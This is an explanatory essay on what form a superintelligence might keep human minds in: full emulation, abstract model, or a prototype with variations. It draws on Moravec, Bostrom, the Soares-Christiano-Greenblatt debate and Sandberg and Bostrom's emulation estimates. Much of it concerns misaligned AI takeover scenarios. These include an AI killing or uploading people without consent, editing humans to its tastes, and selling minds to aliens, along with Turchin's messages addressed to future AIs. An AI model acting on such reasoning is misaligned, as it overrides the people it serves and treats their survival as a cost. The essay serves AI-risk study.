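# Whether a superintelligence would preserve human minds as full emulations, simplified models or a prototype with variations

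## The question and the three options

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. People who speculate about superintelligence have often supposed that it could record human minds and run them on computers, but fewer have asked what it would record. It could copy each brain in fine detail. It could keep a simpler model that needs fewer resources, such as a program that makes a person's choices without simulating the biology behind them. Or it could keep one ordinary human mind and a record of how everyone else's differs from it.

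The question is which form a superintelligence would choose if it kept human minds digitally. It may well not do so, since it might keep nobody or leave people alive in their bodies, but the question would still be worth answering. Much of the answer depends on why it keeps minds, because a copy made for study would have to meet different requirements from one made for trade or out of respect for people's wishes.

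### Where the question comes from

Many of the ideas behind this question come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that models it, compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue, and then cuts the tissue away and moves down a layer. At the end the skull is empty and the program controls a new body. The patient chooses this operation, but in a later essay, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec 1992), the choice belongs to machines. The essay imagines bodiless "superminds" whose affairs are as far beyond human concerns as ours are beyond those of bacteria. A supermind might sometimes recall a human event, much as humans sometimes think about a particular bacterium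 under a microscope. With enough effort, Moravec thought, it would recall a person so exactly that the person would be alive inside the recollection. He allowed for both faithful and loose copies, since some recollections would be historically accurate and others "artistically enhanced", depending on the supermind's purposes.

Moravec did not think a living brain was necessary either. According to Ed Regis's account, relayed in The New Atlantis, *Mind Children* describes a scenario in which a powerful enough supercomputer brings back long-dead people, such as Isaac Newton, from whatever information about them survives. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in an Elon University collection of predictions, Moravec concluded that we are much more likely to be living in a vast simulation than in the original version of history, because the original happens at most once.

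The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that idea more rigorous in his 2003 paper on the simulation argument. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation at our stage survives to technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs many simulations of its ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. The argument only works if simulated ancestors have experiences, so Bostrom assumed that a copy of a brain accurate to the level of individual synapses would have them.

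Since 2023 the question has also come up in a dispute over whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) would spare anyone. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them while using the energy of the Earth and the sun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that killing everyone might gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. But if an AI built an optimised facsimile of humanity because it cared a little about something human-like, he would not count that as sparing us.

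This question concerns the options between the saved brain-state and the facsimile. Resource use alone may not decide it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that keeping humans alive only as uploads (minds copied into computers) might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, so little that a less demanding form would save almost nothing. The wider dispute over takeover outcomes continues. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, while Greenblatt gives more weight to the outcomes in between.

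### Three ways to keep one person

Dorothy Pell is an invented person, a 61-year-old bus driver in Leeds. She has been afraid of dogs since one bit her when she was six. She plays the cornet badly, and she has not spoken to her brother since they quarrelled over their mother's house. In this example, a superintelligence has a complete record of her brain and is deciding what to make from it.

A full emulation is a program that reproduces one particular brain's causal workings closely enough to do what that brain would do. Dorothy's emulation has a counterpart for each of her neurons and for each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. It updates them from moment to moment by rules that match the behaviour of real neurons. When the simulated eyes deliver the image of a dog, activity spreads along connections that the bite altered fifty-five years ago and produces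 fear, as it would in her brain, without any line of code specifying that she is afraid of dogs. A whole-person emulation also simulates her body. Synapses are an example here, since the right level of detail (the finest parts that the program represents separately) could turn out to be coarser or finer.

An abstract model is a simpler system that keeps some features of a person and drops the rest of the mechanism. Dorothy's model takes in a question or a situation and returns what she would say or do. It may contain an entry that reads "afraid of dogs", or it may have learned the pattern statistically from a record of her behaviour, and no part of it need correspond to any part of her brain. These models vary enormously in scope. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, published on Cold Takes, gives the very crude example of the American football player Jerry Rice in the video game *Madden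 NFL 98*. The figure runs, jumps, catches, drops the ball and responds to tackles as much like the real Rice as the designers could manage in 1997, and it can do nothing else. A better model would cover more of a person's life. The features it should keep depend on its use, so a model built to predict Dorothy's votes doesn't need to include her cornet playing.

A prototype with variations is one typical human mind, kept as a template, together with recorded or generated differences from it. The template already has what nearly everyone has, such as the ability to recognise a face, keep their balance and feel embarrassed. Storing Dorothy then takes only a list of her differences, including the dog bite, the cornet, the Leeds accent and the brother. The superintelligence applies the list to the template to recover her, or something like her. If it generates the differences instead of recording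 them, the result is a person who could have lived but never did. A similar idea appears in writing about the resurrection of the dead. *The use of the human mind's universal model as a starting point* includes a proposal to simulate a single mind history that fits the known starting conditions, with random values where the historical facts are unknown. This takes less computation because only one person has to be simulated.

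These definitions can overlap. The prototype differs from full emulation only when the list of variations leaves something out. Suppose Dorothy's list recorded every synapse at which she differs from the template. The template and list together would then reproduce her scan exactly, and the prototype would just be a compact way of storing a full emulation. In data compression, such a record is called lossless. A list of two hundred lines is lossy. It reproduces Dorothy only approximately, because anything it omits comes from the template instead.

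The line between emulation and model is also unclear. Moravec expected that human minds living among faster artificial ones would be under pressure to streamline. They would start by replacing the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret sense data with simpler programs that had approximately the same net effect on consciousness. Colours, smells and faces would remain, but only in the details a person notices. A Dorothy treated like this is an emulation in the middle and an abstract model around the outside. Moravec imagined the replacement continuing inward, one mental process after another, until what remained was no longer human in any sense. He did not say which step would make it so, and it's not obvious that any single step would.

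### Simulation, emulation and model

Writers on this subject use terms loosely. Moravec wrote of "downloading" a mind where most people now say "uploading". *Digital People FAQ* describes digital people as extremely detailed simulations of specific people, which this report calls emulations.

Simulation is the broadest of the terms. A simulation is a program that steps through the successive states of a real or invented system at a chosen level of detail. Weather forecasts, for example, come from simulations. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the inner workings of a particular system faithfully enough to stand in for it. For example, software can emulate an old games console on a new computer, so that the old games run unaltered. A model is a simplified representation that keeps what matters for some purpose and leaves out the rest. The chess program that Moravec gives as an example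 of a mind without a body also illustrates a model. It operates on a compact mathematical description of positions and moves, which leaves out the wooden pieces and the staring opponent.

The difference matters because good behaviour can make a model look like an emulation. *Digital People FAQ*, from Cold Takes, describes the game designers improving their Jerry Rice year after year, until he gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. It concludes that he would then have a mind that works just like the real one. That doesn't follow from the behaviour alone, because the designers might have copied the mechanism in Rice's head or used many shortcuts that happen to give the same results. Perhaps no set of shortcuts could keep giving the same results across a whole life, but that would be a substantive fact about minds and needs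 its own argument.

### Storing a mind and running one

To "keep" a mind can mean storing a scan of it or running that scan. A scan is a record of a brain's structure and state, and it has no experiences while in storage. If the superintelligence scans Dorothy on a Tuesday and first runs the scan ten thousand years later, she wakes up thinking it is still Tuesday. Moravec described copying a mind to something like magnetic tape as insurance. If an accident destroys the machine you inhabit, someone reads the tape into a blank computer, and the result is "another you minus your experiences since the copy". In a later essay, he remarked that a thousand years on a passive storage medium might seem like no time.

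If a superintelligence never runs a person's scan, it is hard to see how she is better off than if it had deleted the file. A stored scan preserves the option to run her, and that option can be worth something to somebody, which is why Soares's alien buyers make sense. Moravec's superminds have to run the people they recall, because nobody is alive in a record that only stores facts about a person and is never run.

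Storing a mind and running it also take different resources. Storage needs a durable medium and some maintenance, while running needs surroundings and computation for every moment of the life. Moravec pointed out that a person floating in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and he concluded that even an uploaded mind needs the steady illusion of a body. This difference applies to all three options, so a superintelligence could easily store everyone while running only a few. The same program can also run on several machines at once, or a thousand times faster than the original brain.

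### Three tests

Whichever form the superintelligence picks, we can ask whether the result behaves like Dorothy, whether it has experiences, and whether it is her.

The behaviour test is the only one that an outsider can check directly, and a system can pass it to varying degrees. It covers both what Dorothy did and what she would do in situations she never met. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so a fair standard is that the copy should differ from Dorothy no more than she herself differs between a good day and a bad one. Moravec's surgeon applies a small version of this test to each layer of tissue, adjusting the program until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.

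The experience test is whether the running system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. The answer depends largely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), not the material that plays the role. If functionalism is true, a program whose states play the same roles as the states of Dorothy's brain has the same mental states as Dorothy.

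The identity test is whether the result is Dorothy herself or a different individual who resembles her. Even perfect copying doesn't settle this. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of an existing mind is a new person or another instance of the old one.

Passing the behaviour test leaves the other two open. Suppose the superintelligence keeps only the abstract model of Dorothy, and her brother writes to it. The reply rejects his apology in the words she would have chosen. He writes again to ask whether it feels anything, and it answers that of course it does. An accurate model would say this whether or not it felt anything, because Dorothy would have said it, so he learns nothing about its experiences from the answer. Now suppose the superintelligence starts a second run of the same model, and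 he receives two equally convincing letters signed Dorothy. He cannot tell from them whether he is hearing from his sister, from two strangers with her opinions, or from nobody.

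## Why a superintelligence would keep human minds, and what each reason requires

A superintelligence with no reason to keep human minds would probably not keep them in any form. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued for this from the AI's use of energy, and also because people who had just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could become a real rival. He also compared people to horses, whose numbers fell once cars could do their work. People keep the remaining horses mostly because they are fond of them.

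A superintelligence will copy Dorothy Pell only if it has a motive, and writers on the subject have suggested five. It might respect what she wants, or like humans a little. It might hope to sell her to another civilisation, or want to study her. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs it is watching how it treats her. A copy that is ideal for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

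### How strong the motive has to be

Christiano estimated that an AI would gain a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He reasoned that keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by something more like a month than a year, and that a month's delay would lose it very little of what it could eventually reach. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought there was roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight each other or kill people in order to win.

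Greenblatt made more detailed estimates in September 2025, in his notes for Redwood Research. He estimated that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, but more than the trillionth or so he allowed for uploads alone. He guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of all people die in expectation. He thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but gave a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing one another.

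He became somewhat less optimistic in the comments. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided that the AIs care about trade with parties they cannot contact and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something as bad to them, from about 25% to about 35%, and left his estimate for something like extinction at about 25%. He had become more optimistic in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he cut his estimate of the chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%.

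All of these numbers, Christiano's included, are personal guesses. Greenblatt described his notes as "pretty low-effort", and one reader complained of having no idea how seriously to take the percentages. The numbers are useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Nobody in the exchange disputes that sparing humans would take only a small fraction of the resources a superintelligence could reach, but they disagree about whether it would give up even that much.

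In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt explained that nearly all of the AI's loss from keeping people alive comes from delay. To keep people in their bodies, the AI has to wait while it moves them into shelters, and to upload them it has to wait while it gathers and scans them. He thought the delay was comparable for both forms. Once the people are safe, giving them an entire star for the long term uses far less than one part in 10^20 of all galactic resources.

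If he is right, a superintelligence that has already scanned Dorothy would save almost nothing by reducing her to a simpler model, and would save more by never scanning her. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humanity will probably survive with very little power, describes how a stingy superintelligence might do this. The superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the humans in the first generation's society. This plan, a prototype with generated variations, would preserve a human future, but the commenter accepted that it would kill everyone now alive.

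### Respect for what people want

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on AIs having a very modest respect for humans. Humans probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources, and training on human writing might give AIs a similar attitude. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* described this attitude as respect for the boundaries of beings that matter morally. An AI with this attitude would leave humans alone because they already exist, but it wouldn't want to create them if they didn't.

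This kind of respect is owed to particular people, which rules out most of the options that use fewer resources. Dorothy already exists and has wishes, whereas a bus driver whom the superintelligence generates from a template had none before it made her, so making her satisfies nobody's wishes. An abstract model of Dorothy might please her brother, who would like a reply to his letters, but it does nothing for Dorothy if she wants to go on living.

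A full emulation might keep a person alive, if she would accept it as herself. Many people wouldn't. One reader of the Redwood Research notes expected that a significant portion of the population, including many religious people, would find uploading more frightening than ordinary death. Greenblatt had already allowed for this by counting an upload without consent as a death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. So a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive would emulate those who agreed and leave the others in their bodies. On Greenblatt's estimates, it would easily have enough resources to do so.

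The words "on reflection" cause trouble, though. Another commenter imagined an AI deciding that it knows better than you do what you will want after a month's thought, and uploading you today. The AI could also limit Dorothy's choices to dying, living in a basic shelter, or becoming an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most people would probably pick the upload, and the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt answered that an AI motivated by people's wishes would naturally avoid uploading those who regard it as death, since keeping them physically alive takes so few extra resources. I'd add that predicting what Dorothy would conclude after a month requires a model that can think like her for a month, so a superintelligence may have to build the copy she would object to before it learns that she objects.

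A critic in the same comments called this kind of respect a very narrow target among all possible minds, and said that if we had reason to expect a superintelligence to have it, the problem of aligning AI would be 90% solved. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of it, however narrow the target is, and the critic answered that this was generalising from one example. One species is weak evidence about minds in general, but an AI trained on human writing isn't a random draw from all possible minds, so the human example should be some evidence about such an AI.

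### A slight liking for humans

A superintelligence might also like humans the way some people like horses. Unlike respect, this is a liking for a kind of thing, so the AI can satisfy it with any suitable member.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, and Soares think that a weak liking would probably not preserve us as we are. They argue for this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the online supplement to their book of that name. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

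1. Suppose an AI picks up a weak preference for something like "free people getting what they want", along with millions or billions of other preferences. (They doubt that it would, but grant it for the sake of argument.)
2. Preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature also dislike suffering, so with enough power they might give anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive, or get rid of the larvae.
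3. A superintelligence would have the technology to make any such change.
4. Among its other preferences, some would probably favour changes to humans.
5. So it would keep humans that it had edited to suit itself.

Soares had used the same analogy with Christiano to explain the facsimile, saying that humans who preserved the environment might also change it to suit their own tastes.

Suppose the superintelligence enjoys human conversation and dislikes fear and grudges. In Dorothy's case, it would remove her memories of the dog bite and the quarrel over the house, and it might improve her cornet playing. The result would be a cheerful bus driver from Leeds, built on the human template with variations that the superintelligence chose. If it only likes the way humans look and talk, an abstract model that reproduces those traits would be enough. One reader of the Redwood Research notes observed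 that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet, and suggested that a cheap fake could satisfy an AI's wish for living humans.

A separate problem is that "people getting what they want" can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean granting every wish without safeguards, in which case humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that. It could cover all animals, so that the AI builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes a version in which the AI digitises everyone's brain, puts the results in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master that environment then rule it until the stars die out. This outcome would be just as bad if every copy were a perfect emulation, so accurate copying does not protect anyone from a motive that is slightly wrong.

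The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. Conservationists might edit the larvae, but few of them object to anything about robins. The AI has to object to something in humans before it edits them. If it has billions of preferences, it seems likely to object to something, but the argument doesn't show how large its edits would be. It might remove only a fear of dogs, or it might remove the ability to disagree with the AI, which is a much larger change.

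Greenblatt replied that he had already counted preferences of this kind. He gave about an 8% chance that AIs would actively want something that kills many people, and a 4% chance that this would cause extinction. He thought that AIs, on reflection, would probably endorse something less specific than detailed preferences about the humans who happen to be alive. He also noted that an AI can use the Earth for something else and still preserve its people with few resources. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants edited humans could make them separately and leave the originals alone. But it would do so only if it also cared about the originals. That requires some of the respect discussed above, which an AI could lack even if it liked humans.

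Caring slightly about something doesn't imply devoting a fixed share of your resources to it. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. That person doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still use all its matter for something else. Even a tiny fraction of an AI's resources could also be a large amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate of about four billion reachable galaxies. A billionth of that is four galaxies, and a trillionth is about 400 million stars, assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy.

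Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, even after learning how large they are. Humans seem to have this, since few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics found it strange to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignores how much it is giving up will make bad decisions elsewhere. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relayed Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving the Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving you a couple of dollars, which doesn't happen. The reply was that billionaires face far more small requests than they can meet, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case that would take few resources to save.

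The critics are right that the share has to be argued for and doesn't follow from the word "slight". Whether there is a share affects the form in which human minds are kept, as well as their chance of survival. An AI that sets aside a fixed share for humans has more than enough to emulate everyone in full and no reason to use less. If an AI instead decides the best use of each block of matter separately, it will look for the smallest thing that satisfies its liking, which is much more likely to be a simplified model.

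### Trade with those who value humans

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them if another party would give it something in return. That party could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets in space. The AI could also trade with a party it never meets. In this acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does the other a favour because it expects the favour to be returned. Greenblatt relied on both kinds of trade. When someone asked how much of his optimism came from trade and how much from AIs themselves caring about people, he guessed 60% trade and 40% caring.

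A commenter on the Redwood Research notes objected that this assumes the buyers want what we want. Some might, such as an altruistic civilisation that cares how people's lives go. It could offer more for people who had stayed alive and free, with a star system of their own, than for people stored as files.

Other buyers might prefer a stored copy of humanity to a running one. Suppose the AI keeps humanity running on a small share of its resources for a million years before it meets any aliens. Humans would have changed by then, partly because of those conditions. A buyer who cares about humanity might regard the result as stunted and pay more for an untouched copy from the beginning, which it could start up in better conditions. Buyers who are only curious would want genuine specimens, as a museum does. They might put them in what the commenter called a nice zoo, without caring whether the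 specimens would rather be somewhere else. The commenter thought aliens might respect our agency more the way we respect a tree's than the way we respect a dog's.

Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something as bad for humans as death. That seems a fair point about buyers who sympathise with humans, since they would presumably ask what humans want, but it is weaker for collectors. The commenter thought even a 10% chance that trade leads to humans straightforwardly surviving was too high, whereas Greenblatt's 75% is for trade giving AIs an incentive to keep humans alive. These estimates are further apart than any in the dispute over costs.

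The AI has to decide how to preserve human minds before it knows which buyers exist or what they will bid. A full scan suits the widest range of buyers, because it can be run for those who want living people and stored without being run for those who don't. Only the few buyers who insist on an uninterrupted original would reject it. Having more possible buyers should also raise the price.

If a superintelligence kept human minds to trade them, simplified models and a prototype with variations would be worth less than full emulations. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), which Alexey Turchin wrote partly for AIs to read, lists humans among the assets that an AI might trade with aliens or sell to a benevolent AI. It notes that each person contains a lot of unique information, which takes few resources to preserve and is almost impossible to reconstruct. A buyer can't get this information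 elsewhere. A civilisation that has seen one human template can probably generate its own people from it, but it can't generate a particular person who lived. A careful buyer would also want evidence that the seller hadn't invented that person, and an abstract model offers little to check.

The seller may never run an upload, since keeping it paused takes less computing power. Greenblatt expected that at least some uploads would be run, because running a few takes so little that almost any motive is enough. Trade alone doesn't provide that motive unless some buyers care how the uploads were treated before the sale.

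### Study

The best-known version of the study motive comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks used in speech recognition. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that as long as AIs don't understand life and civilisation, they will be "super interested" in humans, but that in the long run they will be more interested in each other. He made the same prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, adding that anybody loses interest in things they understand.

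The prediction follows from a theory of curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed that data interest an observer while the observer is learning to describe them more briefly. Let L(t) be the number of bits the observer needs at time t to encode some data. The interest is then proportional to how fast that number is falling:

I(t) ∝ −dL/dt

So two kinds of data are boring. An observer in a permanently dark room soon predicts everything it will see, so L stops falling. An observer in front of random static can't predict any of it, so L never falls. Data is interesting when it has a pattern that the observer hasn't found yet but can find.

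This theory favours keeping human minds as a prototype with variations. Suppose a superintelligence holds records of a thousand people, each taking a million units of storage, for a total of a billion. If it discovers that 990,000 units are the same in everyone, it can store those once and keep only 10,000 units of differences for each person. The total falls to just under 11 million units, about 1% of the original. On this theory, that much progress is very interesting. It might then find that people bitten by dogs in childhood differ from the template in similar ways, and save a little more. Eventually it stops finding patterns and gets bored. Schmidhuber describes the same process in an observer who has seen many faces, forms a prototype face and encodes each new one by how it deviates.

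A superintelligence could keep Dorothy's record after losing interest in her. The first rule in Schmidhuber's framework is to store everything, since the raw data are the only basis for whatever the observer can know. The rule covers an agent's own observations, which would include a scan of Dorothy. A superintelligence that followed it would compress the scan without losing any data and keep the result, but it would have no further reason to run her.

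Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, and it appears in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wants only simple explanations for complicated observations can manufacture them. It can build devices that each produce a complicated output from a short hidden number, study the output, and then reveal the number. Each device gives it a sudden gain in compression, and it can repeat this thousands or millions of times faster than it could learn anything from humans.

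This seems to me decisive if the AI's *only* goal is compression. It does not rule out studying humans for another purpose, because humans might teach the AI about the universe outside them, and the devices would not. Turchin suggested that an AI would want to simulate the human past to estimate how likely its own development was. That would help it explain why we see no aliens and predict what sort of alien AIs it might meet, which would be useful if it expects to share the galaxy with them.

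To find out what usually happens in history, a superintelligence has to run many simulations with different starting conditions and different people. An exact replay of the twenty-first century shows only what did happen. Dorothy matters to the result only as an example of a Leeds bus driver, so generated variations on a prototype serve as well as she does. A crude model may be enough for anyone who has little effect on events. A few people, such as the engineers who built the first superintelligence, might need full emulation if small details of their decisions changed the outcome.

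The prospect of a superintelligence keeping human minds for study is not very reassuring. The AI would learn less from each additional simulated history than from the one before, and it may learn more about alien AIs by examining itself and other AIs than by examining humans. An accurate simulation of human history would also include its wars and diseases. The research would not require the AI to give the simulated people long or pleasant lives, or to keep running them after the experiment ends.

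### Hedging against a test

The last motive is fear of being watched. Turchin traces the most explicit version to a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised that if humans create a friendly AI, it will simulate the rogue AIs that might have appeared instead and switch off any that destroy their simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knows of the promise can't be sure that it isn't one of the simulated ones, so it has a reason not to destroy humanity. Turchin extended the argument to others who might be testing an AI, including aliens and the owners of a simulation that contains our whole world.

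The reasoning resembles that for buying insurance. Let p be the probability that an examiner will switch the AI off for killing people, and let c be the share of its resources that it spends on keeping them. If the AI would lose everything by being switched off, sparing people is worthwhile when p is greater than c. Turchin estimated that a space habitat for all of humanity, at ten tons of material per person, would take less than one part in 10^11 of the easily available matter in the solar system. Sparing people would therefore be worthwhile even if p were tiny.

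But other examiners could want the opposite, and switch the AI off for *sparing* people. If q is the probability of that, the condition becomes p − q > c, and nobody knows whether p is larger than q. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an alien simulator might be upset if the AI doesn't kill the humans, and that there's no particular reason to think simulators favour AIs that treat us well. They also expect a superintelligence to recognise reality, because the real world is big enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI came to exist. For example, if it makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades follow within a day, and those would be very hard to fake.

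The argument from recognition works better against simulations built by human engineers than against ones run by something much more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about the more capable kind. Turchin answered the objection about opposing examiners by arguing that the two risks are not symmetrical, because an AI can always kill people later but can't undo killing them. This is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't establish that p is greater than q. His own text also shows how easy it is to invent an examiner. To stop anyone else from manipulating future AIs, he lists several statements about himself, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation, and declares that at least one of them is true. An AI that took such claims seriously would have to obey whoever made the most extravagant one. He put the chance that messages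 like his would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%.

If a superintelligence does hedge, the form it chooses depends on what it is hedging against. A stored scan is enough to guard against simple regret. Turchin advises an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them and keeping the information. But someone testing the AI for benevolence might not be impressed by eight billion stored scans, and would probably be less impressed by a set of abstract models that produce reports of happiness. Because the AI doesn't know the examiner's criteria, it should choose what the widest range of examiners would accept, which is people alive in their own bodies, or full emulations running in good conditions with the consent of the people copied. A simplified imitation would save the AI few resources and might look like an attempt to cheat.

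### The motives compared

| Motive | What has to survive | Favoured form | Stored or running | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for what people want | The particular people who now exist, on terms they accept | Full emulation for those who agree; a living body for those who don't | Running | A person who rejects every kind of copy, or who would be content with less |
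| A slight liking for humans | Whatever the AI happens to like about humans | Prototype with variations that the AI chooses; an abstract model if it likes only the behaviour | Running, at least while the AI enjoys it | Some additional respect for the originals |
| Trade | Unique information about real people, with evidence that it is genuine | A scan detailed enough for full emulation | Mostly stored | Buyers who pay for people to have lived well in the meantime |
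| Study by compression | The patterns that people share, and the exact differences between them | Prototype with a complete list of differences | Stored once the AI has learned the patterns | Artificial puzzles that offer faster progress |
| Study to predict aliens | Realistic populations and how their histories vary | Prototype with generated variations; abstract models for minor figures | Running during experiments | Events that depend on small details of one person's mind |
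| Hedging against a test | Treatment that an unknown examiner would approve of | Living bodies or full emulation; a scan if the AI fears only regret | Running for an examiner; stored against regret | Examiners who want humans gone, or confidence that there is no test |

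## Full emulation: how much detail it needs and what it costs

Trade, fear of a test and respect for people's wishes all favour full emulation, or at least a scan good enough to make one. Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal's whole brain, even a worm's, so estimates of what it requires come from engineering proposals and partial simulations. One of the most detailed proposals is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of an expert workshop in Oxford.

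### From a brain to a running person

To emulate Dorothy, the superintelligence first has to scan her brain. Current methods of recording every synapse work only on dead tissue. A laboratory fixes the brain with chemicals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and images each slice with an electron microscope. The slices must be this thin because the narrowest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. This records the brain's structure but not its electrical activity at the moment of death. That loss may not matter much, since surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients can wake with their memories intact.

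Software then extracts the wiring from the images. It lines up the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses. It can split one neuron into two by losing a fibre, or merge two neurons by confusing their fibres. People still have to correct these mistakes, which can take about 40 hours for the local branches of a single mouse neuron.

The wiring shows which neurons can affect which others, but not what happens when they do. For that, the program needs rules that update each part from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I(t) the input it receives. The brain follows some rule f:

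x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t))

It also produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)), such as signals to the muscles. On their definition, a program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its update rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An abstract model of Dorothy could give the right outputs and still fail the second requirement.

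No program is likely to match Dorothy exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the program's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something that Dorothy might have done. They also point out that the builders need not understand how the whole brain works, as long as they get the parts and the local rules right.

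A brain also needs something to perceive and a way to act. In a whole-person emulation, a simulated body turns nerve signals into movement and sends sensations back. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, good enough for the emulation to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. Dorothy could probably get by with an adequate body for a while, but she might have to relearn how to walk, and her cornet playing would depend on how well the program simulated her lips and breath.

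Sandberg and Bostrom scaled up from a simulation of the muscles in one arm to estimate that simulating a moving body with realistic muscles would take about 10^14 operations a second. Simulating surroundings that convince all the senses would take several times that. Together, these come to less than a thousandth of their lowest estimate for simulating a human brain neuron by neuron.

The body takes so little computing only because it is modeled abstractly, with simple equations for hunger, hormones and blood oxygen. A body has several hundred times as many cells as the brain has neurons. If Dorothy's moods depend on her gut in ways these equations miss, emulating the whole person could take far more computing.

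### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, using a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Most levels represent what the coarser ones do and add finer detail. The table gives their estimates for one human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the program represents | Memory (bytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
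| 1. Computational modules | High-level processing of information, as in early AI | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | 3×10^7 | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 5×10^13 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, their firing and their synapses | 8×10^15 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^16 | 10^22 |
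| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins | 10^20 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are inside each cell | 10^21 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3×10^26 | 10^43 |
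| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

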